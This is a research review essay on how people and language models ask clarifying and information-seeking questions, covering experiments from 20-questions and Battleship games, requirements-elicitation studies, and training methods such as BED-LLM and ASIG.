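If asking well is a separate skill, teaching should improve it, but Denney's lessons brought children no lasting benefit, and Courage's clearly helped only one of three age groups. In Denney's experiment, some children watched an adult ask constraint-seeking questions and others watched an adult test one possibility at a time. Ruggeri and colleagues report that the 10-year-olds copied only the constraint-seeking adult, while the 8-year-olds copied whichever adult they had seen. The 8-year-olds had apparently picked up a form of question without understanding why it was better or worse. In a more recent study, asking children to explain carefully chosen evidence improved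 the questions of 6- and 7-year-olds, but not those of younger children.

Practice in one game does not easily carry over to another. Swaboda and colleagues found that playing the maze game first did not improve children's questions about the monsters. They suggest that general cognitive abilities, especially language, may limit what training can achieve.

Even adults don't fully master the skill. Two experiments with 151 children and 101 adults used a 20-questions game in which the first question with the highest immediate information gain led to a longer search, so players had to plan ahead to find the best one. The children, aged around 8 and 10, searched as efficiently as the adults and were equally short-sighted.

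The training results are some evidence against this view, because they suggest that asking well depends on abilities that mature over years rather than on a technique that can be taught in an afternoon. But the lessons were short, whereas a language model can practice on thousands of games and have a program score every question it asks.

### Calculating the best question

One way to test the view on a language model is to leave its knowledge alone and change only how it chooses questions. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, do this while the model plays 20 questions. The name comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing the experiment that is likely to be most informative. On each turn, the method works as follows:

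1. The model lists things that the target could be. It checks each one against the answers so far, and the program drops those that don't fit and treats the rest as equally likely.
2. The model proposes a varied set of questions.
3. For each question and each remaining candidate, the model estimates how likely each answer would be if that candidate were the target.
4. The program uses these estimates to calculate the expected information gain of every question, and asks the one with the highest gain.

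The calculation in step 4 rearranges the standard formula for expected information gain:

EIG(x) ≈ H(p̄(y)) − (1/N) · Σ H(p(y | hₙ, x))

Here hₙ is one of the N candidates, and p̄(y) is the probability of answer y averaged over all of them. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the asker knew the target. Subtracting the second term penalizes questions that have no clear answer. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with made-up values for a game in which the target is a man born in the 20th century:

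| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the target were known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Was this person born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer to the question about metal is hard to predict, but only because few people's taste in metal is known. A method that used only the first term would rate this question almost as highly as the one about Europe.

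Across six models and three sets of targets, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model to ask an informative question. The table shows results for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and for GPT-4o, both of which are now well behind the best models.

| Targets found within 20 questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
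| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with BED-LLM | 63% | 58% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| GPT-4o with BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

With the calculation, the small model found more animals and celebrities than GPT-4o did without it. The calculation adds no facts, so the small model must have already known enough about animals but failed to use that knowledge. But with the calculation, GPT-4o still found far more targets than the small model, especially in the open-ended "things" category. A model that knows less will probably miss more candidates, and the ones it misses cannot influence which question it asks.

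To isolate the effect of choosing the question, the researchers generated candidates and questions as before but had the model judge which question was most informative. GPT-4o found 70% of the animals this way, compared with 93% when the program did the calculation. Llama 3.1 8B found 16% instead of 63%. Each model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the question was chosen. Keeping track of earlier answers mattered even more. When the researchers stopped dropping candidates that conflicted with earlier answers, GPT-4o found only 25% of the animals.

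The method also helps when the model needs information that the user has. When a model could ask five multiple-choice questions to learn a simulated user's taste in films, its recommendations were rated higher with BED-LLM than with prompting alone. They were not rated higher than with prompting alone when the model chose questions only by how uncertain the answers were.

### Training a model to choose better questions

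BED-LLM repeats its calculation on every turn, which makes it slow. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) present ASIG (Amortised Sequential Information Gathering), which uses the same calculation only during training, as a reward. They trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5, while a larger Qwen model answered the questions. The training games had 1,000 targets in 20 categories, such as fruit, furniture and rivers.

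Each training step starts from a partly played game. The model continues the game in eight different ways, each beginning with a new question, and the program scores each continuation:

1. The model samples candidate targets and drops those that contradict earlier answers. If too few remain, it samples again, up to three times.
2. The program draws 15 of the remaining candidates, and the model estimates how likely "yes" and "no" would be for each.
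3. The program calculates the question's expected information gain.
4. It adds a second reward for the course of the game over this question and the next two. A correct guess earns 5 points, and every other question costs 1.
5. It compares the eight totals and adjusts the model to make the better continuations more likely.

The researchers used only the reward for winning during the first half of training, because the untrained models rarely guessed. They then tested the models on 100 animals and 100 plants, two categories not included in training. They also tested their own reimplementation of BED-LLM.

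| Targets found within 20 questions | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

ASIG more than doubled the smaller model's success and ran at least 25 times faster than BED-LLM. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, barely changed with training (from 68.7 to 68.8 for the 7B model, and 76.8 both times for the 14B). These results would be expected if training improved the models' questions without teaching them more about the world.

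In one pair of games, the 14B model had to identify a honey bee, once without training and once after it. The untrained model learned that the animal lived in groups and ate plants, then used its last 14 questions on deer, pigs, camels and other mammals. It never asked whether the animal was a mammal. The trained model asked that first, went on to ask about wings and flight, and found the bee on its eleventh question. The untrained model surely knew that bees are not mammals. Hartmann and colleagues chose this example, so it can't show how common such mistakes are.

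Some of the improvement may have little to do with informative questions. The trained 7B model also guessed earlier than the untrained one, and a player who rarely guesses can't win. The researchers did not separate the effect of rewarding information gain from that of rewarding wins. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained a different model with ASIG's information reward alone. When it asked without reasoning first, as Hartmann's models did, it was no better than the untrained model. The reward for winning may therefore account for much of ASIG's success.

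Transfer to medical diagnosis was slight. In MediQ, a benchmark based on patient records, a model questions a simulated patient and then answers a multiple-choice question about the case. Training on 20 questions raised the 7B model's accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6% and reduced how often it committed to a wrong answer from 36.1% to 33.4%. The 14B model's accuracy barely changed (54.1% to 54.2%), and it committed to wrong answers slightly more often. Without this training, the 14B model was 7.4 points more accurate than the 7B model, a difference about eight times as large as the 7B model's gain from training. But part of this lead may come from the larger model knowing more medicine when it answers, rather than from asking better questions.

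### Asking for what the user has not said

What a user knows is less predictable than the answers in 20 questions, which are familiar things. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on writing tasks, such as planning math lessons for young children, from 25 professional fields. The model saw the goal and the basic facts, but not the recommended procedure or the requirements for the finished text. It could ask up to five questions of a simulated user who had this hidden information. Each question earned a reward of 1 if the user's answer drew on any of the hidden sentences, and 0 otherwise.

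GPT-4o then wrote the text in every case, so differences in the results came from the questions. On average, the texts met 65% of the requirements when the trained Qwen model asked the questions, compared with 50% when the untrained one did and 51% when GPT-4o did. Training the Qwen model to imitate artificial example conversations lowered the result to 46%. So a small model can learn to ask more useful questions than a more knowledgeable one, though copying examples did not work in this case.

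Three people also compared the small trained model's output with that of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 30 tasks. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20% of the time, with the rest ties. For outlines of the finished text, the figures were 50% and 22%. However, the judges rated the questions on how much they would inspire new ideas in a brainstorming session, rather than on how much they would reveal about what the user wants. One of the trained model's questions about the math lessons was how to create a flexible lesson plan that adapts to students' engagement. A simulated user that has been given the procedure can answer that, but a teacher who came to the agent for a lesson plan might not be able to. The reward may also favor broad questions over precise ones, because it doesn't depend on how much a question reveals.

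*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* uses a reward closer to the formula, based on how much the user's answer raises the probability that the model gives to the user's true goal. The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to ask questions on behalf of agents that handle customer requests for a shop or an airline. Its questions raised the average success rate across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. Questions from an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, without this training, lowered it slightly, to 23.0%. The training used only shop requests, yet most of the improvement came on the airline tasks. This is some evidence that the model didn't simply learn about shops, although there were only 50 airline tasks.

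Training also taught this model to ask fewer questions, because asking nothing scores zero and a useless question can score below zero by distracting the model from what it already knows. With one of the agents, the average fell from 4.2 questions per task to 1.3. With the same agent, DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, asked 3.9 questions and succeeded about as often (18.1%, compared with 17.8% for the trained model). But that agent succeeded only 18% of the time even in the full-information condition, so the test could hardly have shown which model asked better questions.

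Computing the reward requires knowing the user's true goal, which is available in a benchmark but not in ordinary use. Other training methods also need a known answer. Li and colleagues reward a question for making a fixed reference model more confident in the correct final answer, and add a bonus for asking when the query is ambiguous. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards the amount of new information in the answer to each question. It adds the average final score of conversations that continue from that point, so a question can also be rewarded for the follow-ups it makes possible.

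### How far the skill depends on knowledge

ASIG takes its candidates and its estimates of the answers from the model being trained. If the model's candidates don't include bees, a question that would separate bees from mammals earns little or no reward. BED-LLM has the same weakness, which may be why it did worse than the untrained 14B model on animals.

Kriz and colleagues therefore used sources outside the model they were training, a fixed list of 200 animals and GPT-5's estimates of how each question would be answered for each animal. They trained a small open model, Gemma-4-E4B, to reason before asking, and rewarded it for expected information gain. The trained model found more targets than the untrained one among animals, and among plants, celebrities and countries, which the training had not covered. It also beat BED-LLM and ASIG in most categories. Without the training, reasoning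 before asking reduced the model's success in all four categories.

The same approach also worked on medical questions. The researchers trained the model on games in which it had to guess a disease, then let it ask a simulated patient in MediQ five questions. GPT-5 made the diagnosis from the conversation, so the small model's medical knowledge could affect the result only through its questions. Training raised accuracy from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 skin cases whose diagnoses were not in the training games, and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties. These gains are only four and five more correct diagnoses, but they are larger than those from ASIG.

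Models can also be trained to look ahead when choosing questions. In an artificial diagnosis game, some questions revealed nothing at first but made later ones more useful. A model rewarded for the information gained over two turns learned to ask these questions, and it identified the disease much more often than a model rewarded for a single turn. The benefit was smaller in ordinary 20 questions.

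These results support the idea of a general skill, because the model improved on subjects that its training had not covered. But the training still depended on someone supplying good knowledge. In another experiment, Kriz and colleagues trained one model on 100 varied animals and another on 100 mammals, and told both that the target was an animal. The second model got almost no reward for asking "Is it a mammal?" during training, because the answer was always "yes". It later did worse than the untrained model on animals that were not mammals. It also did worse than the first model on mammals, perhaps because its training covered a narrower range of features.

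ASIG's 14B model gained little from training, which raises a different doubt about this view. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the larger model was already more capable, so training had less to improve. If so, much of the skill may come with size and general training, and it would be harder to separate from knowledge than the 7B results imply. This explanation fits the animal results better than the plant results. On animals, the untrained 14B model found 35.0%, far more than the trained 7B model's 21.0%. On plants, the trained 14B model found only 13.6%, less than the trained 7B model's 16.6%. BED-LLM found 21.0% of the plants using the same 14B model's knowledge, so the trained model still had plenty of room to improve.

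## The view that knowledge makes agents assume instead of ask

An agent that knows that most people with a messy desktop want folders can make folders without asking. Folders are its default, which it assumes the user wants unless told otherwise. On this view, agents that know more have more defaults, so they ask less, even when a particular user wants something unusual.

Knowledge can make an agent assume instead of ask even if everything it knows is correct. If p is the probability of the likeliest meaning of the request, no question can raise the agent's chance of acting correctly by more than 1 − p, and this limit shrinks as knowledge raises p. Suppose nine in ten users want folders, and interrupting a user is again as bad as a 0.15 drop in the chance of acting correctly. An agent that knows this will never ask, because a question can raise that chance by at most 0.1. It will therefore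 act incorrectly for every user who wants something else.

If this view is right, people and models that know more should ask fewer questions, and should skip some that they needed to ask. Much more evidence supports the first prediction than the second.

### Learning a text editor

At a research seminar on computer techniques, Naomi Miyake and Donald Norman noticed that beginners asked few questions, while expert programmers asked many and eventually dominated the discussion. To explain this, they proposed in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known* (Miyake and Norman, 1978) that people who know too little about a subject lack the framework to form a question, and people who know it thoroughly have no gaps left to ask about. The number of questions should therefore rise and then fall as knowledge increases, and the peak should come at a higher level of knowledge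 for harder material.

They tested this on 60 psychology students who knew nothing about computers or text editors. Half of the students first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning one text editor's commands for printing, deleting and adding a line. All 60 then read either an easy or a hard manual for a different editor. The easy manual taught five commands in everyday language and began with concrete examples. The hard manual taught seven commands and three special characters, and began with abstract explanations. Each combination of training and manual had 15 students. They read the manual one or two sentences at a time and said every question and thought aloud, but the experimenter never answered.

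| Average per student | Easy manual, novices | Easy manual, trained | Hard manual, novices | Hard manual, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20.9 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Concepts asked about | 15.1 | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| Questions containing the student's own guess | 7.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Concepts asked about, adjusted for talkativeness | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The count of concepts leaves out repetitions, rephrasings and questions without real content. The last row adjusts that count for how talkative each student was. Before reading the manual, all the students read deliberately obscure instructions for Owari, an African board game. None of them knew the game, so differences in how much they asked about it should reflect talkativeness. Each extra question about Owari went with about 1.7 extra questions about the editor, so Miyake and Norman divided each student's count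 by 1.7 times the number of Owari questions. A student who asked 5 questions about Owari and then asked about 17 concepts in the manual would score 2.0.

The pattern matches the prediction, but the evidence is stronger for the easy manual than for the hard one. With the easy manual, trained students asked about fewer than half as many concepts as novices, with or without the adjustment. With the hard manual, the difference between 12.5 and 15.3 is small compared with the variation within each group and could be due to chance. It becomes statistically significant only after the adjustment, partly because the novices who got the hard manual happened to ask the most about Owari (7.2 questions, against 4.7 to 5.5 in the other groups). The experiment also tested only two levels of knowledge, too few to trace a whole curve.

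The paper's title describes only the rising half of the curve, though Norman wrote in a tribute, *In memory of Naomi Miyake* (Norman, 2015), that anyone who has read the title need not read the paper. The stronger result is that less than an hour of training made people ask much less about easy material. This agrees with van der Meij's review, where people who knew less asked more in nine out of ten studies.

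Miyake and Norman counted questions but did not score how informative they were or check whether the trained students were right not to ask. A trained student who asked nothing about deleting a line may have understood the new command, or may have wrongly assumed that it worked as in the old editor. The closest measure of quality is the count of questions that contained a guess, such as "Is NED a person?" instead of "What does NED stand for?" (NED was the editor's name). With the easy manual, about a third of the novices' questions contained a guess, compared with just under a quarter of the trained students'. So there is no sign that the trained students asked fewer but more pointed questions.

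### What software analysts ask their clients

Before a company builds software for a client, a requirements analyst usually interviews the client to find out what the software should do. The analyst is in much the same position as an agent with an incomplete request. Researchers have long argued about whether analysts should already know the client's business.

In *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews* (Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi, 2012), final-year information systems students prepared interviews about subjects like a university library or a law firm, with classmates playing the clients. Later, they worked in teams to interview real clients. The researchers counted a question as specific if it concerned details of the client's work, such as "What happens when a reader does not return a book on time?" General questions, such as how many people will use the system,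 could be asked about almost any project.

| Average number of questions prepared | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Class exercise, specific | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Class exercise, general | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Real clients, specific | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Real clients, general | 8.3 | 6.4 |

Students who knew the subject prepared a larger number of specific questions, as the view that knowledge improves questions would predict. The differences in the number of general questions could be due to chance. The knowledgeable students prepared at least as many questions in total as the others, so these counts do not show that knowledge makes people ask less. But the counts cover only questions prepared beforehand, and knowledge might also affect what an analyst follows up on during the conversation.

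The evidence that students assumed instead of asking comes from what they said afterwards. One who had skipped questions that seemed trivial realized later that this had "basically decided the answer for the customer", who might have answered differently. Of 239 statements about the effects of domain knowledge, 222 described benefits and 17 described drawbacks. Of those 17, 15 came from students who had the knowledge, and only four concerned skipped questions. However, analysts who skip a question often never learn what the answer would have been, so these statements probably understate the problem.

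Hadar and colleagues also interviewed five professional analysts with 8 to 16 years of experience, who took the drawbacks more seriously. All five agreed that domain knowledge can give an analyst a fixed point of view. Four agreed that analysts miss information because a question seems too trivial to ask, while the fifth argued that clients would bring up anything important themselves. One analyst admitted to sometimes interrupting clients and then finding out that they had meant something else. Another pointed out that a consultancy earns its fee fastest by duplicating its previous project, a shortcut that knowledge makes possible but that is motivated by money.

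Knowledge also helped these analysts in ways that a count of questions does not capture. They shared a vocabulary with the client, could tell during the interview whether an answer was relevant, and knew which topics they had to cover. Hadar and colleagues summarize earlier research by Pitts and Browne, who found that stopping after covering a mental list of issues is one of the more effective ways to decide when to end an interview. Analysts need to know the subject to have such a list, but they can overlook whatever is missing from it. In experiments by Wiley, which Hadar and colleagues also summarize, people with deep knowledge of a subject got stuck on familiar solutions to creative problems, and warning them not to rely on their knowledge did not help.

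In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo tested whether analysts find out more when they know the subject, using 14 master's students in Madrid. Each student interviewed a client about one familiar and one unfamiliar subject, for about 30 minutes each, and then wrote down what the software needed to do. Three months later, after a course on requirements, 13 of them did this again with two new subjects, a kiosk for university enrolment and a system for trading stocks.

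The students captured 7.3 percentage points more of the relevant information when they knew the subject, and their interviews were shorter (24 minutes on average, against 30). Aranda and colleagues suggest that they may have inferred some of the client's needs instead of asking about them. If so, many of the inferences must have been right. But the score was the percentage of the true requirements, concepts and processes that appeared in a student's report, so a wrong assumption lowered it only by replacing something true, even if the client would have had to pay for an unwanted feature as a result.

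The students also did 20.9 points better after the course, nearly three times the benefit of knowing the subject. The course may not explain the whole gain, since the students had also practiced and the subjects were new. Still, the result fits the view that asking well is a separate skill better than it fits either view about knowledge.

### Adding someone who does not know the subject

If experts assume too much, a team might benefit from a member who knows nothing about the client's business. Niknafs and Berry, in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, argue that experts fall into a "tacit assumption tarpit", while an outsider will ask about what everyone else takes for granted. They trace the idea to a 1969 software conference, where one speaker recommended having "some intelligent ignoramus" read a system's documentation to find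 the holes. The speaker added that such people are hard to keep because intelligent people soon learn what they didn't know.

Niknafs and Berry asked 40 teams of three to spend half an hour thinking of features for a word processor that handles both left-to-right scripts (such as English) and right-to-left scripts (such as Hebrew and Persian). They chose this subject because students in Canada tend to know either a lot about it or nothing. They compared four groups of ten teams, which differed in how many members were outsiders who knew nothing about the subject. The median number of ideas was 12 for teams with no outsiders, 16 with one, 17 with two and 31.5 with three.

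The effect of the mix was not statistically significant despite the apparent size of these differences, and teams with the same mix also varied a lot. Teams made up of outsiders also consisted almost entirely of software engineering students, while teams without outsiders had hardly any and were mostly graduate students. Having more computer science or software engineering students did have a significant effect. The experiment also had no client, so it measured how many ideas people had rather than what they asked.

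A talk about this research, *The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Idea Generation*, describes a session in which four of a software company's experts worked with four outsiders from a university. The experts said the session produced ideas they would not have had themselves. This adds a little evidence for the argument about tacit assumptions, which predicts that result, but four more experts from another company might have had the same effect.

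### Language models and ambiguous questions

Language models know far more facts than any analyst, and they rarely ask about ambiguous questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, with 4.3 possible readings on average. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

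Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered between 86% and 93%. No model asked for clarification on more than 5% of the questions, and the average was 1.2%. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. The prompt also asked the models to answer the question, which does not encourage them to ask for clarification.

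The researchers then repeated the test, giving the models Wikipedia passages about each question. This compares each model with and without the added information, so differences between models in reasoning or training cannot explain the result.

| Average of the ten models | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to clear questions | 54% | 67% |
| Correct answers to ambiguous questions | 46% | 55% |
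| Clarifying questions about clear questions | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Clarifying questions about ambiguous questions | 1.2% | 0.4% |

When given more information, the models became more accurate and asked even less, as this view predicts. The passages did not show which Annie the user meant, so they gave the models no good reason to stop asking which one. However, the models rarely asked to begin with, so the drop was only four or five questions per model, out of 575.

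Passages in a prompt also differ from knowledge that a model acquired in training. Su and Cardie suspect that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, and don't check whether it can still be read in several ways. A model that knows a lot about film from training, but has no passages in its prompt, doesn't get that sign.

Comparing the models with each other does not support the view. If knowledge alone discouraged asking, the most accurate models should have asked the least. Without passages, GPT-4.1 answered 69% of the clear questions correctly and the smaller of two Qwen models answered only 26%, yet both asked for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous questions. Claude Haiku asked the most (4.9%), although its accuracy fell between theirs, at 46%. How a company trains its models may matter more than what the models know. Su and Cardie attribute the low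 rates of asking to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful. If they are right, different rewards could lead a model to ask more without reducing its knowledge.

The title *Knowing but Not Showing* refers to a further test in which the models classified each question as ambiguous or clear. Nine of the ten correctly labeled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, far more than they had asked about, but the same nine also labeled between 30% and 68% of the clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the clear ones, so if it had asked for clarification whenever it flagged a question, it would have interrupted most users whose questions were clear. The larger Qwen model flagged 70% and 68%, so it barely distinguished the two kinds. The models were therefore worse at identifying ambiguity than the title suggests.

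### When not asking is right

Defenders of a silent agent can reply that asking has a cost, and that an agent should pay it only if a wrong guess would be worse. If the user's answer would settle the matter, guessing is the better choice whenever

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess < cost of asking

where p is again the probability that the guess is right. Suppose p is 0.9 and answering a question takes the user 30 seconds. If a wrong guess takes one minute to put right, guessing loses 6 seconds on average, so the agent should guess. If it takes ten minutes, guessing loses a full minute on average, and the agent should ask.

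This reply explains some of the behavior that looks like a failure. Someone who wanted a different Annie can say so in a few seconds. A model could also serve the user well by naming the actress in each version, but Su and Cardie would count that as answering without asking a clarifying question. Human analysts have another reason not to ask. According to earlier work that Aranda and colleagues cite, elementary questions use up interview time and damage an analyst's credibility with the client.

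People seem to weigh these drawbacks when they work together. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied 100 conversations in the building game Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure and gave instructions to the builder, who placed the blocks. The conversations contained 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "that" or "the red end". Only one was even loosely related to a later clarifying question.

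The ambiguity usually did not matter. An architect who said "that's perfect" might have meant the last block or the whole structure, but the builder had nothing to fix in either case. When it could have mattered, builders usually placed the blocks and then checked with a question such as "like that?". They did ask in advance about details the architect had left out, such as the color or direction of a row of blocks. Sometimes what they had worked out so far gave them a good guess, and they asked about it instead of assuming it was right, as in "Are we repeating the structure?"

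Even in Minecraft, guessing sometimes led to extensive changes later, as when an architect asked for "the same thing on the other side" and the builder went ahead without asking. When Madge and colleagues gave a language model the same instruction, it asked whether the new part should mirror the old one. Overall, though, the models asked about few of the 16 phrases that referred unclearly to something in the game world. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of them, more than any other model, and the human builders asked about none. The comparison favors the models, which were prompted to ask whenever an instruction might be unclear. Madge and colleagues did not measure whether the extra questions would have led to better building.

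The builders could guess with little risk because the architect saw each block as they placed it and could correct them immediately. An analyst's client may not see a wrong assumption until the software is finished, and a coding agent that guesses silently can leave its user in the same position. Acting first and then checking, as the builders did, also works only if the action can be undone. An agent could sort the files on a desktop into folders and then ask "like that?", but asking after deleting them would be too late.

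## Do stronger models ask better questions when the possibilities are known?

If knowledge improves questions, a model that is stronger overall should usually ask more informative ones. If asking well is a separate skill, the stronger model's questions may be no better than a weaker model's. If knowledge leads models to make assumptions instead of asking, the stronger model should ask fewer questions. This is easiest to test in games, where the rules can fix the set of possibilities and a program can then calculate how much information each question gains.

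### From human players to language models

Rothe and colleagues collected 605 questions from 40 people playing a version of Battleship. Each player saw 18 partly uncovered boards of 36 squares, each hiding three ships. For each board, the player typed one question that a single word or number could answer. The researchers wrote each question as a small program. Running the program on every board that fits the uncovered squares shows how the question divides the possibilities. On one board, "Do the purple and the red ship touch?" was a good question, while asking for the color of square A1 gained nothing because the uncovered squares already implied the answer. People favored questions that were informative and short, and a model had to include both preferences to produce questions like theirs.

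Grand and colleagues later gave the same boards to GPT-4 and to CodeLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters. The human questions yielded 1.27 bits of information on average, and 97% of them yielded some information. GPT-4's questions averaged 0.77 bits, and only 59% yielded any. When GPT-4 couldn't see the board, its questions still averaged 0.60 bits, so many of them were probably questions that tend to work on any board. But when the researchers sampled ten questions from either model and kept the one with the highest calculated gain, that question beat the average human question. Both models could propose good questions but couldn't reliably pick them out, like the models that Choudhury and colleagues tested with BED-LLM.

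*Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2023) found that GPT-4 did much better at 20 questions than people or the small open model Vicuna 7B. The players had no list of possibilities, so the researchers counted wins instead of bits. GPT-4 won 49% of its games on 30 everyday things and 59% on 30 celebrities. On the same items, people won 24% and 31%, and Vicuna 7B won 11% and 5%. The weaker models started guessing single items too early, repeated questions in slightly different words, or contradicted earlier answers, and none of these mistakes comes from a lack of facts about the target.

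Knowledge did play some part in GPT-4's lead, since some of its questions about celebrities' lives and work required specialist background. But knowledge could also mislead it. In all five games where the answer was "yoga mat", GPT-4 asked whether the object was made of plastic, was told "yes", and then considered only things that people typically think of as plastic, so it never found the answer.

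Zhang and colleagues also replayed the last turn of games about everyday things, but had a different model guess. They scored each game from 0 to 1, with more points for faster wins. When GPT-4 guessed in Vicuna's games, the score barely rose, from 0.07 to 0.08, because Vicuna's questions had not ruled out enough possibilities. When Vicuna guessed in GPT-4's games, the score fell from 0.26 to 0.10, because Vicuna couldn't work out what the answers to GPT-4's better questions implied.

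### Collaborative Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) turns Battleship into a game for two partners to study asking and acting together. The Spotter sees the ships on a board of 64 squares, while the Captain starts with a blank board. On each turn, the Captain either shoots at a square, which reveals what is there, or asks the Spotter a question. An agent with an incomplete request faces a similar choice between acting and asking. The Spotter can only answer "yes" or "no", so the Captain can't, for example, ask for the coordinates of all the ships. The partners win if they sink every ship within 40 shots and 15 questions.

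Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, taking turns in the two roles. The human Spotters answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, so a Captain can't fully trust what it hears. The researchers adjusted expected information gain to allow for wrong answers:

EIG(q) = H(ε + (1 − 2ε) · p) − H(ε)

Here p is the probability that the true answer is "yes", ε is the probability that the Spotter answers incorrectly, and H is the entropy of a yes/no outcome with the given probability. As in the BED-LLM calculation, the second term subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that is unrelated to the target. Here, that uncertainty comes from the Spotter's mistakes.

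In the experiments, ε is 0.1. For a question that divides the boards evenly, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.469, so no question can yield more than 0.531 bits. A question with a one in four chance of a "yes" yields 0.41 bits, compared with 0.81 if the Spotter were always right. A 10% error rate therefore removes about half the information from a good question.

Three models played the Captain in 54 games each, always with GPT-5 as the Spotter. Llama-4-Scout is a small model and GPT-4o is a larger one, and neither reasons before answering. GPT-5 is a large model that does reason first. All three are now well behind the best models. The targeting score in the table combines the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship squares the Captain found, and a perfect game scores 1.

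| Captain | Targeting score | Questions per game | Average gain (bits) | Questions that gained nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.35 | 2.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.24 | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 14.1 | 0.30 | 14.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 0.2% |
| Program that never asks | 0.614 | 0 | – | – |
| Random shots | 0.317 | 0 | – | – |

GPT-5, the strongest model, asked the best questions. They came close to the maximum information gain, were almost never redundant, and were better than the average human question. GPT-5 and the human players also saved some questions for later, while Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all 15 at the start.

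The program in the fifth row asks no questions and shoots at whichever square is most likely to contain a ship, given the shots so far. It did as well as people who asked eight questions per game. The questions probably helped those people, since pairs who asked more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), but people are worse than a program at working out where to shoot. Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o asked nearly twice as many questions as people did but scored far below the program.

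### Choosing questions, shots and when to ask

Grand and colleagues then took parts of the Captain's job away from the models and gave them to a program. The program keeps a large sample of boards that could still be the true one. After each answer, it gives more weight to boards that agree with the answer and less to the others, without ruling any out, because the Spotter may be wrong. It uses this sample in three ways:

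1. To choose a question, the language model proposes up to ten, and the program calculates the gain of each and asks the best one.
2. To choose a shot, the program adds up the weights of the boards that have a ship on each square and picks the square with the highest total.
3. To decide whether to ask, the program estimates how likely its best shot would be to hit after hearing the answer. It multiplies that by 0.95, a small penalty for waiting, and asks only if the result is higher than the chance of a hit now.

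The third method comes close to calculating decision value, because it depends on how much the answer would improve the next shot. If the best shot has a 50% chance of hitting, a question that would raise this to 55% is worth asking (0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52), but one that would raise it to 52% is not (0.95 × 0.52 = 0.49).

| Targeting score | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
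| Program chooses questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Program chooses shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Program chooses both | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| Program also decides when to ask | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tested |

Better questions alone barely helped the weaker models. The average information gain of Llama-4-Scout's questions nearly doubled, from 0.24 to 0.47 bits, matching GPT-5's, but its score rose by only 0.026, and GPT-4o's by 0.021. Having their shots chosen for them helped far more, which suggests that the models could not turn answers into good shots. Their results as Spotters also suggest this. With the whole board visible, Llama-4-Scout answered 62% of people's questions correctly and GPT-4o 68%, compared with 92% for GPT-5. A model that struggles to judge statements about a board it can see will also struggle to work out which hidden boards an answer rules out.

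With all three methods, Llama-4-Scout scored higher than GPT-5 did without them and beat it in 67% of matched games. It also cost about a hundredth as much to run. The methods added no knowledge about ships or anything else, so the original gap between the two models in this game was mostly due to calculation. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the methods, perhaps because it already does something similar when it reasons.

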